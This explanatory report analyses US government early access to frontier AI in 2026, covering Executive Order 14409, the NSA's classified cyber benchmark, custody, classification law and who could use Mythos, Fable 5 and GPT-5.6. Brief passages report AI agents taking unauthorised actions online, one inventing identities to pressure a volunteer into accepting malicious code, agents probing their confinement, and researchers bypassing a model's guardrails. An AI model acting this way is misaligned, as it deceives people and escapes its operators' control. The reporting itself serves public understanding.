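# Exclusive government access to frontier AI when security agencies control it

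## The argument, its terms and the American institutions involved

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the United States, private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build them. In June 2026 President Donald Trump asked developers to let the government examine some of these models before release and gave a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency inside the Department of Defense.

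One objection to this arrangement concerns political power more than the safety of the models. An agency that examines the most capable AI can, in principle, also use it, and the agency answers to the president. The executive branch might then have the best models before Congress, the courts, opposition parties and the public do, or might be the only one to have them. People in office could use that advantage against their rivals and make themselves harder to vote out.

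Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. The agency that oversees frontier models gets each new one first.
2. Secrecy keeps everyone else from using the model, or from learning what it can do.
3. The resulting gap is useful against political rivals at home as well as against foreign states.
4. Outsiders would find misuse hard to notice and hard to stop.
5. Those in office can therefore achieve incumbent entrenchment: they can use the office to make their removal from it less likely.

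The policy researcher Merve Hickok (2026) makes the case about secrecy and oversight in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, have developed the argument about seizing power.

The claim that the NSA gets models first is mostly factual. Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government up to 30 days of pre-release access, meaning use or testing of a model before the developer offers it to others. The scheme is voluntary, so the NSA gets only what companies choose to share. Its deputy director wants access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies take part, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The NSA is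 also first only after the developer, whose own staff have worked with the model all along. Early testing does not establish exclusive access, which is the stronger condition of using a capability that no rival institution can obtain at the same time.

The secrecy is also real, at least around the testing. The government classifies its benchmark, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that on September 10 the White House had still not published the testing framework it finalised in August. Hickok points out that nobody has to give Congress an unclassified summary of the results and that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has no role. But a secret test does not keep anyone from using a model once the developer has released it. The claim that others cannot learn what the government knows is therefore well supported,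 but showing that they cannot get the model requires separate evidence in each case.

The claim that exclusive access would be useful in domestic politics is a prediction that researchers can partly test. The NSA's threshold concerns cyber capability, and a model that can find flaws in the software on a foreign ministry's mail server can do the same on a political campaign's. How much a governing party would gain from that, and whether AI can persuade voters, are empirical questions. Researchers can check what rules now exist for detecting and stopping misuse, but they can only forecast how well those rules would work under pressure. The record of earlier secret programmes is the best guide to that.

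Entrenchment is a prediction throughout the argument. It would happen only if officials wanted to use the advantage, their subordinates went along, and the advantage was large enough to swing an election or defeat an attempt to remove them. A reader who doubts this prediction can still accept the rest of the argument and conclude that the government's rivals are at an unfair disadvantage.

The critics do not object to government testing itself. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls pre-release security review reasonable in principle, since governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades. Hickok accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. De Mooy objects to the discretion officials have. She notes that export-control officials long published the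 encryption key lengths and processor speeds that triggered a review while keeping their assessment methods secret, and she thinks officials could do the same for AI. She argues that without published thresholds and time limits, a company's treatment depends on its relationships with officials and often on politics.

### Four gaps that people confuse

"The gap" can mean at least four things, and an argument about one may not apply to another. An opposition party that wants to protect its email is a convenient test case.

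The time gap is the government's earlier use of a capability, and lead time is how long the government holds that capability before others have an equivalent. If an agency can search the party's email software for flaws four weeks before the party's own technicians can, it has four weeks in which to find a way in. Lead time can differ from the official review period. A rival developer might release a comparable model on the tenth day, which ends the lead early, or the original developer might never release its model, in which case the lead lasts until somebody else catches up.

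A capability gap exists when the government has a safeguards-off version, a model supplied without the public version's refusals and filters. General release does not close this gap. The party's technicians may have a model with the same name, but it will refuse to write a working exploit that the agency's copy would write. Private organisations can also have privileged access, in which case the gap separates vetted users, including the government, from everyone else. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that since April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, both strong at finding and exploiting software flaws, to approved security partners. Around 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, worked with Mythos in its first month.

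The knowledge gap concerns test results. On December 2, 2026 the NSA and two other federal cyber offices confirmed that American developers had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and saw no immediate and widespread threat, but they did not name the affected systems, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) noted. There is a good reason to withhold the names, since identifying a weak cipher helps criminals attack it. But this means that a party choosing its software could have full use of the same models and still not know which systems are weak, while a few agencies and companies do.

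Scale depends on computing power. Two organisations may have the same models and the same information, but one may be able to run ten thousand copies at once and the other only ten. This gap comes from differences in money and data centres, not from secrecy. An agency may have far more computing power than a political party's headquarters and much less than the company that built the model.

Each gap has a different remedy. Releasing a model to everyone on the same day removes the time gap but not the gaps in knowledge or capability. Publishing results, or showing them to a committee, addresses the knowledge gap. Closing the capability gap would mean giving vetted access to institutions outside the executive branch, for example to the staff who defend Congress's networks.

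### Three degrees of custody

Security-agency custody means control of a model by a defence or intelligence body. The degree of control can vary, and much of the disagreement about the 2026 arrangements arises because people have different degrees in mind.

Testing is the lightest form of access. The agency runs the model to measure what it can do, and the developer keeps the model and sets conditions. Executive Order 14409 allows such conditions, including limits on use, so a tester need not become an operational user. Three days after the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trump issued a national security memorandum that directs defence and intelligence agencies to cooperate with AI companies so that agency staff can widely use the strongest models. An agency that has finished testing a model may therefore go on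 to use it under a separate arrangement.

Deciding who gets access is a greater power. Under the order, the government works with developers to choose trusted partners, the organisations that receive a restricted model before general release. Hickok objects that this lets an intelligence agency help choose which outsiders get privileged early access to the country's most capable models. This matters even if the agency never runs the model, because an organisation left off the list is at a disadvantage. In August, De Mooy found no published criteria for the selections made so far.

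Possession is the strongest degree of access. The agency has the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, on its own computers. The developer can no longer see what the agency asks of the model, withdraw it, or enforce refusals. The order provides for "access", which could mean an account on a company's servers or a delivered copy, so its text does not establish possession. Of all the degrees, possession would make a lasting capability gap easiest to create and hardest for outsiders to observe.

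### The institutions

The NSA collects foreign electronic communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It shares a campus at Fort Meade, Maryland, with Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. Breaking Defense (2026) described the NSA's role under the June order as central. After consulting other officials, the agency's director designates covered frontier models, which are those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The agency also has a unit for securing AI, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. The name follows an executive order in which Trump renamed AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the effects of that change at NASA. In these official titles, the phrase means AI in general, not a system beyond human ability.

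The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and can issue directives that bind civilian agencies. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* describes CISA's June 10 directive on software vulnerabilities as the clearest enforceable civilian measure to follow the order. Under the order, CISA's tasks include helping federal agencies, state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, but the listed recipients do not include Congress, the federal courts or political parties.

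The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the civilian tester. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, NIST (2025) presented Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's plan to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its current mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, is to be industry's main point of contact, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations.

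CAISSI matters to the argument because it could check a monopoly of knowledge in the intelligence agencies, but it is poorly equipped to do so. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will politicise the center's findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

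According to that report, the three would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross's office is part of the Executive Office of the President and coordinates cyber policy across the government. The June order gives him a consulting role in designating covered models. He doesn't run an intelligence service, but he is much closer to the president's political staff than the NSA's testers are. Anyone making an argument about entrenchment has to explain how a capability would get from those testers to the political staff.

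The main overseers outside the executive branch are the House and Senate intelligence committees, which supervise the intelligence agencies largely in secret. Members of both parties sit on them, so the opposition party is always represented. But the president may limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to the Gang of Eight, which consists of both parties' leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each committee.

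### The president's control of classification

The president has a great deal of control over what anyone outside the executive branch can learn about a classified test. The authority usually cited for this power is the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan, a labourer at a refit facility for Trident submarines in Bremerton, Washington, lost his job after the Navy denied him a security clearance because of his history of drinking and past criminal convictions, two of which he had not disclosed. The Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, could not review the substance of the Navy's decision to deny the clearance, because Congress had not given the Board that power.

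Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion went further than the question required. He wrote that the president's authority to "classify and control access to information bearing on national security" comes primarily from the Constitution and exists without any grant from Congress. He qualified this by writing that courts have been reluctant to intrude on military and national security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

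Government lawyers soon stretched the broad passage. In a brief in another case, the Justice Department (1988) cited *Egan* as support for a presidential power to decide whether an individual has a need to know a particular item. Under the need-to-know rule, classified information goes only to people whose duties require it, usually as judged by the agency that holds it. Blackmun's sentence does not mention need to know. He wrote about judging a person's trustworthiness for positions in the executive branch, which members of Congress and judges do not hold.

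Louis Fisher of the Law Library of Congress later reviewed more than 180 judicial decisions that interpreted *Egan*. He found that incidental passages in the opinion had led to misconceptions, and that nothing in it gives the president a "plenary or exclusive power" over classified information (Federation of American Scientists, 2009). Some courts have refused to defer completely to the executive where Congress had already legislated.

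So the president can keep the NSA's benchmark and results secret on his own authority for now, and *Egan* would not by itself defeat a statute that required officials to share them. The power is also limited, because classification has long applied to information that the government owns, produces or controls. That plainly covers the results of an NSA test, but it fits a model on a company's servers much less well, which is one more reason why possession matters.

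### Four questions for every case

Atomic secrets, telephone surveillance, spyware and frontier models have little in common technically. Four questions make them comparable.

Naming the office that had access and its degree of custody is useful because "the government" can mean a test team at Fort Meade or the president's own advisers.

Exclusive access lasts from when the government can first use the capability until the people without it get an equivalent, whatever the official timetable.

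Exclusive access can shut out Congress, the courts, the opposition and the public to different degrees. For example, eight legislators may have been briefed but barred from discussing the briefing with their colleagues, while a judge was told nothing.

Whether a government could use its technological lead at home depended on what the technology did, what the law allowed and whether anyone tried. A monopoly on a new warhead does not help a government read its domestic opponents' messages, but a tool that breaks into telephones works on their phones as well as on a foreign general's.

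## Executive Order 14409 and the NSA's classified test of AI models

Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Section 3 sets out the rules on early access to frontier models in fewer than 400 words. He gave three officials 60 days to turn them into a working scheme: the Treasury secretary, the defence secretary acting through the NSA's director, and the homeland security secretary acting through the director of CISA. They had to consult the president's science adviser, the Commerce Department and, through the National Cyber Director, the White House chief of staff, who is the president's most senior aide.

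### Section 3, clause by clause

Clause (a) requires the three officials to build the classified benchmark of hacking tests and choose the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides whether a given model passes that threshold. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the head of CISA, but does not need their agreement.

The tests cover only cyber capability. A model that wrote unusually persuasive campaign messages but was poor at finding software flaws would not qualify, and section 3 would not give the government early access to it.

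Officials share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might never learn how its own model scored. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complained that a developer can decline to join the programme but can't refuse the label, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). He is right about models already on sale, which the NSA can test as any other customer could. Before release, the agency generally needs the developer to give it access. Under Section 3, the label imposes no duty on developers and only marks the models that the government would like to see early.

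Under clause (b), a developer may ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered. It may also give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", though it can offer less time or none. Press accounts often describe this as 30 days before public release, which can make the government's lead look smaller than it is, because the partners may get the model before the public does. If the government gets the full 30 days and the partners then have the model for two months before anyone else, a political party that is not a partner gets it three months after the government did.

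Nobody has publicly settled how the 30 days work. De Mooy argues that the government's review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its July release left undefined when the period starts, what justifies an extension and what happens when it ends.

The last part of clause (b) gives two aims for the joint choice of trusted partners, promoting "secure innovation" and protecting critical infrastructure. It sets no criteria for that choice, so a court, a congressional office or a campaign has no claim to a place on the list and cannot show that officials wrongly left it off.

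Clause (c) bars anyone from reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence or permit, but it does not remove the government's powers under other laws. Later in June the government used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market temporarily, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

### The 90-day draft

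Trump had nearly signed a different version on May 21. The White House had invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony but called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way to Washington, according to Lawfare. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the leaked draft, which gave the government up to 90 days with a model before trusted partners got access. The signed order cut this to 30 days but left the rest of section 3 almost word for word the same.

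PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) relays reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and former White House AI adviser David Sacks opposed parts of the draft and that OpenAI supported it. Sacks reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating, that a review could slow them down and that a voluntary scheme might later become compulsory. Other reported objections concerned the Treasury's role and whether companies could still share models with allied countries for testing. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders, however, had written to Trump asking him to sign the order and calling for more oversight of frontier models.

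After the signing, Sacks called the move to 30 days a "game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying a release. The industry's allies won a shorter time gap, but the signed order kept the secret benchmark, the NSA director's power to designate and the joint choice of partners as drafted.

### CAISI's tests and the halt to its reports

Before June, the federal government tested unreleased models mainly through CAISI (now CAISSI). The Biden administration had made voluntary arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic for limited safety testing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. In early May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but officials were not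 blocking releases.

CAISI also published some of its findings, including two evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A member of Congress or a campaign's security staff could read those reports. This narrowed the gap between what they knew and what the executive branch knew, though CAISI did not give them access to the models.

By May the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should run the tests, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports while agencies put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal's unnamed sources said Cairncross, the National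 Cyber Director, was among the officials who gave the instruction, and they linked it to fears that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing for the government's own use. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort". The Associated Press also found that the centre had stopped publishing, so there is stronger evidence for the halt than for why it happened or who ordered it.

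On June 26, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican like the president, asked Cairncross and Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to change course. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), published by his office, he supported the effort to secure critical systems and said he valued the NSA's expertise. But he wanted CAISI's civilian testers to work alongside the NSA and publish "to the extent possible". He argued that outside researchers build on public findings and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He did not argue that secrecy gave the president too much power.

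On October 16 NIST, the NSA and CISA jointly published ten recommended practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breaks its operator's controls. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the advice includes limiting what agents can reach and expecting them to find weak points in their confinement. This is useful to developers, but outsiders cannot use it to find out what the government has learned about any particular model.

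### The unpublished framework

The officials had until August 1 to design the voluntary scheme. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted a White House official saying they had met the deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. On August 4, White House staff went through the document with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Forlini's sources still called it a draft.

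The White House did not plan to publish the framework. Only companies that took part in the process would learn the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and companies that were not invited did not know what was in it. It was also unclear who the trusted partners would be and whether they could include foreign governments.

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so keeping the framework secret was a choice. The White House official responded that officials need not "broadcast" something to everyone just because it is unclassified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

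One public provision excludes open-weight models, whose learned numbers anyone can download and modify. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that the White House told developers about the exclusion. It weakens the security case for the testing programme, since criminals can download these models too. It also limits the government's lead, because people outside the government can soon get something close to what the NSA saw early if the best open-weight model is only a little behind the best closed one.

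### Testing and operational use

The order neither authorises nor forbids operational use of a model during the 30 days. Clause (b) gives "access" to "the Federal Government" as a whole, without limiting it to a test team or even to the NSA. The order leaves the conditions on "use" and nondisclosure to the framework, which the White House has not published.

Suppose that NSA testers discover that an unreleased model can break into a popular make of office router. The order does not settle whether they may pass the method to the agency's own hackers, whether they must warn the manufacturer or whether they may keep the results after the 30 days. The order also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the repair of software flaws, but does not require testers to send it their findings. It is also unclear whether "access" means the model as the public will get it or a version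 with its safeguards off.

The nondisclosure terms read most naturally as a promise to the developer that officials will not leak its secrets. Broad terms could also discourage officials from telling anyone how they used the model, and the order makes no exception to these terms for congressional committees or inspectors general. The order adds no reporting duties, but agencies must carry it out "consistent with applicable law", so it cannot cancel those Congress has already imposed.

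Trump's intentions for use outside the 30 days are much clearer. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he issued three days after the order, requires agencies to give security staff the strongest models "without delay". It gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing to close the gap between what the public could use and what their own staff could use. The administration therefore thought in June 2026 that its security agencies were behind the public. That is evidence against the idea that they already had a lead in everyday use, though it is little guide to how long they would stay behind.

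The memorandum would also weaken developers' control over their own models. Agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer that objected to an agency's use of its model could then not lawfully switch it off, so the agency would have one of the main benefits of possession even if the model stayed on the company's servers. Trump also told agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

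The memorandum also bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", and it holds agency heads accountable for compliance. The surveillance rule adds little, because it forbids only what the law or the agency's own rules already forbid. The memorandum does not specifically ban using AI to help a political party or candidate. It also provides for a classified annex, due in early September, so the public cannot read all the rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the civil liberties language as "lip service".

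The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference on August 27 that the agency wanted every model and would "take advantage of that". He did not say which models it already used or whether any developer had given it an unreleased one. DiMolfetta points out that, besides an account or a delivered copy, "access" could mean receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba's remarks also did not show that the 30-day programme was fully running.

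The best evidence of use beyond testing comes from a New York Times report, which DiMolfetta relays. Current and former officials told the newspaper that the NSA was experimenting with versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Looking for weaknesses in foreign networks is close to espionage, even if the agency calls it evaluation. Both uses are ordinary NSA business, and neither is directed at Americans.

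Parts of the agency also temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute, so the government's hold on that model was not secure in the summer of 2026. Kosiba said that a human would always "double-, triple-check" the agency's compliance with surveillance law. Such a check could catch an analyst's mistake, but it protects less well against an order from above, because the checkers work for the agency that received the order.

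### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Two later initiatives widened the White House's role. In September the administration reached an accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which by then owned Musk's AI company. Officials and the companies met on December 3 to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and would have minimum standards for its internal controls by the end of January 2027. Each would also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. The companies would coordinate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).

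These auditors will examine the companies to see whether a model is safe and whether it gets into computer systems in unexpected ways. An official using an obedient model for a bad purpose is a different problem, and the milestones announced in December include no outside check on what the NSA or any other agency does with a model.

The other initiative is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4. He chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Clayton's office oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies. According to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026), the force will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. Clayton has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and what the federal government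 should do. The other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

The force reports to the president and to Susie Wiles, his chief of staff. This shortens the route from the testers at Fort Meade to the president's political staff. The head of the intelligence agencies now also runs AI policy and answers to Wiles on it. But the tasks that Clayton described are advisory. Reviewing how companies report breaches does not require running a frontier model, and intelligence directors already had access to the president before October.

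### Secrecy, voluntariness and the case for outside checks

Among the critics, De Mooy proposes the most detailed rules for the tests. She wants published thresholds and time limits, and a stated standard of evidence. When a review's time limit expired, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. Developers would get written reasons for decisions and could appeal to another authority. The government would publish each year how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. If the agencies failed to report, they would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and repeated failures would send the scheme back to Congress.

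Hickok objects more fundamentally. She would have built on CAISI and its existing agreements, and had the government write a public evaluation standard. She compares the order with the rules for approving drugs and testing vehicle safety, in which agencies combine published criteria, public comment and records that courts and journalists can eventually examine.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu focuses on a conflict in the NSA director's role. The director helps set the standard and then decides alone whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch an error. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the models. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on AI developers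 for money. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

Liu's assessors would be independent of the companies but much less so of the executive branch. The Defense Department would choose them, they already work for the agencies that run the benchmark, and federal officials would make the final decision. They could catch a badly designed test but would be poorly placed to stop a president who wanted to misuse a model. Published partner criteria would help more with that, because an organisation that met them and was still turned down could show that officials had treated it unfairly.

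Defenders of the order have a strong argument for early access. Models like Mythos can find thousands of unknown flaws in common software faster than people can repair them, so officials need time to fix the worst ones before criminals get the same tool. Defense One (2026) reported that Representative Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, said in May that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools. Support for the NSA's role therefore extended beyond the president's party. But this argument justifies a head start for the people who do the repairs, including the technicians who look after Congress's email, so it does not justify excluding them.

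The argument that publishing the tests would help attackers is a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, but not the framework or the bare results of a safety evaluation. On the day the White House briefed companies in private, Britain's AI Security Institute announced that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. It also described the worst case, in which an agent invented online identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code. A government can evidently publish such findings without publishing its tests.

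Cairncross defended this approach at the Black Hat security conference in August, saying that any formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours of adoption and that he preferred a "flexible, adaptable structure" in which the government and companies exchange information. He has a point about detailed technical thresholds, but a deadline, a right of appeal or an annual count of reviews would not go out of date when a better model appeared.

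The scheme is legally voluntary, which protects developers. A company that distrusts the NSA can withhold its unreleased model, which it could not do under a licensing system. De Mooy doubts that the choice is free in practice and thinks the companies probably decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying. The June export controls and the threat of lost contracts support her view, while OpenAI's reported backing of even the 90-day draft counts against it. In any case, only developers and the government decide whether to take part, so an opposition party has no say in whether the executive branch sees a model three months before the party does.

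De Mooy's proposals would do much to address that delay. A firm deadline for each review would limit the government's lead, and annual figures would reveal any review that had dragged on. But her five questions concern how the government treats developers, customers and the public, not what officials did with a model while they had it. Finding that out would require a record of the government's use of each model and someone outside the agency with the right to read it.

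## Who was allowed to use Mythos, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026

Company statements and press reports show who had which frontier model in 2026, and when, but no public log shows how officials used them. In April, Anthropic chose who could use its strongest model. By July, according to press reports that the White House disputes, officials were deciding which organisations could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

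### Mythos Preview, April to June

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public. According to Anthropic, the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and comparable tools would soon spread to people who would misuse them. The company wanted the software's maintainers to fix the flaws first, so it set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to chosen organisations for defensive work.

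Anthropic's named launch partners for Mythos included Amazon Web Services, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, as well as the largest software companies. The company also gave the model to more than 40 organisations it did not name. The NSA was one of these, according to a source in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). It was unclear how the agency was using the model, though most other users were searching their own networks for flaws. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through the UK's AI Security Institute. Meanwhile, the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security.

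In April, the NSA was one of about 50 users to whom Anthropic, a private company, had given access to Mythos. It had no lead over Microsoft or Cisco, whose engineers could look for the same flaws at the same time. On April 17, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the government's use of Mythos with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to reports, they discussed which departments should get the model. The reports don't suggest that Wiles's office wanted to run it.

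Other parts of the executive branch had to wait. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that, on launch day, an Anthropic official said the company had been briefing CISA and the Commerce Department on the model's risks and benefits. Later in April, CISA still could not use it, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*, although the Commerce Department's testing centre was reportedly already working with it. The Treasury and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, were negotiating access for more civilian agencies. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and it was unclear whether the turmoil there had slowed its request.

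CISA got full access around June 10, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). That was at least seven weeks after the NSA. Even then, Cairncross's office had not set clear rules for how CISA should use the model. Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026) reported that officials had been discussing whether CISA should coordinate scans of federal agencies' networks. During those weeks the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks, had the best available tool for finding weaknesses, while CISA, which protects civilian networks, did not. There is no evidence that anyone planned this, and CISA's shrinking budget and staff may be enough to explain the delay.

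No opposition party was on the published list of partners, but opposition parties probably benefited from the programme. Google and Microsoft both had the model, so a party that uses their email services would receive any fixes they made. By June 2 the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The programme would not help with a custom voter database or a small supplier's software that no partner had examined.

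On the day Trump signed the executive order, Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. It said it had first worked closely with the American government and others for several weeks. At the start of June, then, Anthropic planned to spread the model well beyond the United States.

### The June export controls

Ten days later, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were now subject to export controls. Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic would need a licence to provide them to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic intended for general use, with weaker abilities in hacking, biology and AI research.

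An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed it could bypass Mythos's safeguards. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* attributes the warning to Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, but identifies the model as Fable 5. He told White House officials that researchers had got past the model's guardrails, and the president agreed that this was a risk. Amazon's cloud business was a Glasswing partner, so a company with privileged access helped prompt the restrictions on everyone else.

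The official also told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and had turned to export controls when that failed. This is the clearest evidence in 2026 of White House opposition to a wider release. The official explained that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks.

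The controls applied only to foreigners. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it suspended both models for everyone, and millions of Americans lost access.

DiMolfetta (2026) reported on June 23, in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, that parts of the NSA had lost Mythos 5 too. If other parts of the agency still had the model, they were using it while Anthropic's commercial customers could not. That would be the closest any agency is known to have come to exclusive access in 2026, and it would have lasted two weeks at most.

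On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group of "trusted" American companies and agencies, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Their foreign employees could use it too. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world on July 1. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government on giving Mythos to a broader group.

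The return of Fable 5 ended the wait for the public, including a campaign's technicians, but the selected agencies and companies had Mythos 5, which was better at hacking. The Commerce Department could also still withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

### GPT-5.6 and the request to OpenAI

OpenAI faced a similar demand but no formal order. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of organisations. In a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI said it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. It said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, and had told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began a post with "Bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

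According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the federal government vetted the partners, whereas OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. OpenAI may still have chosen every partner itself, and it did not say whether officials had removed anyone. It also said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

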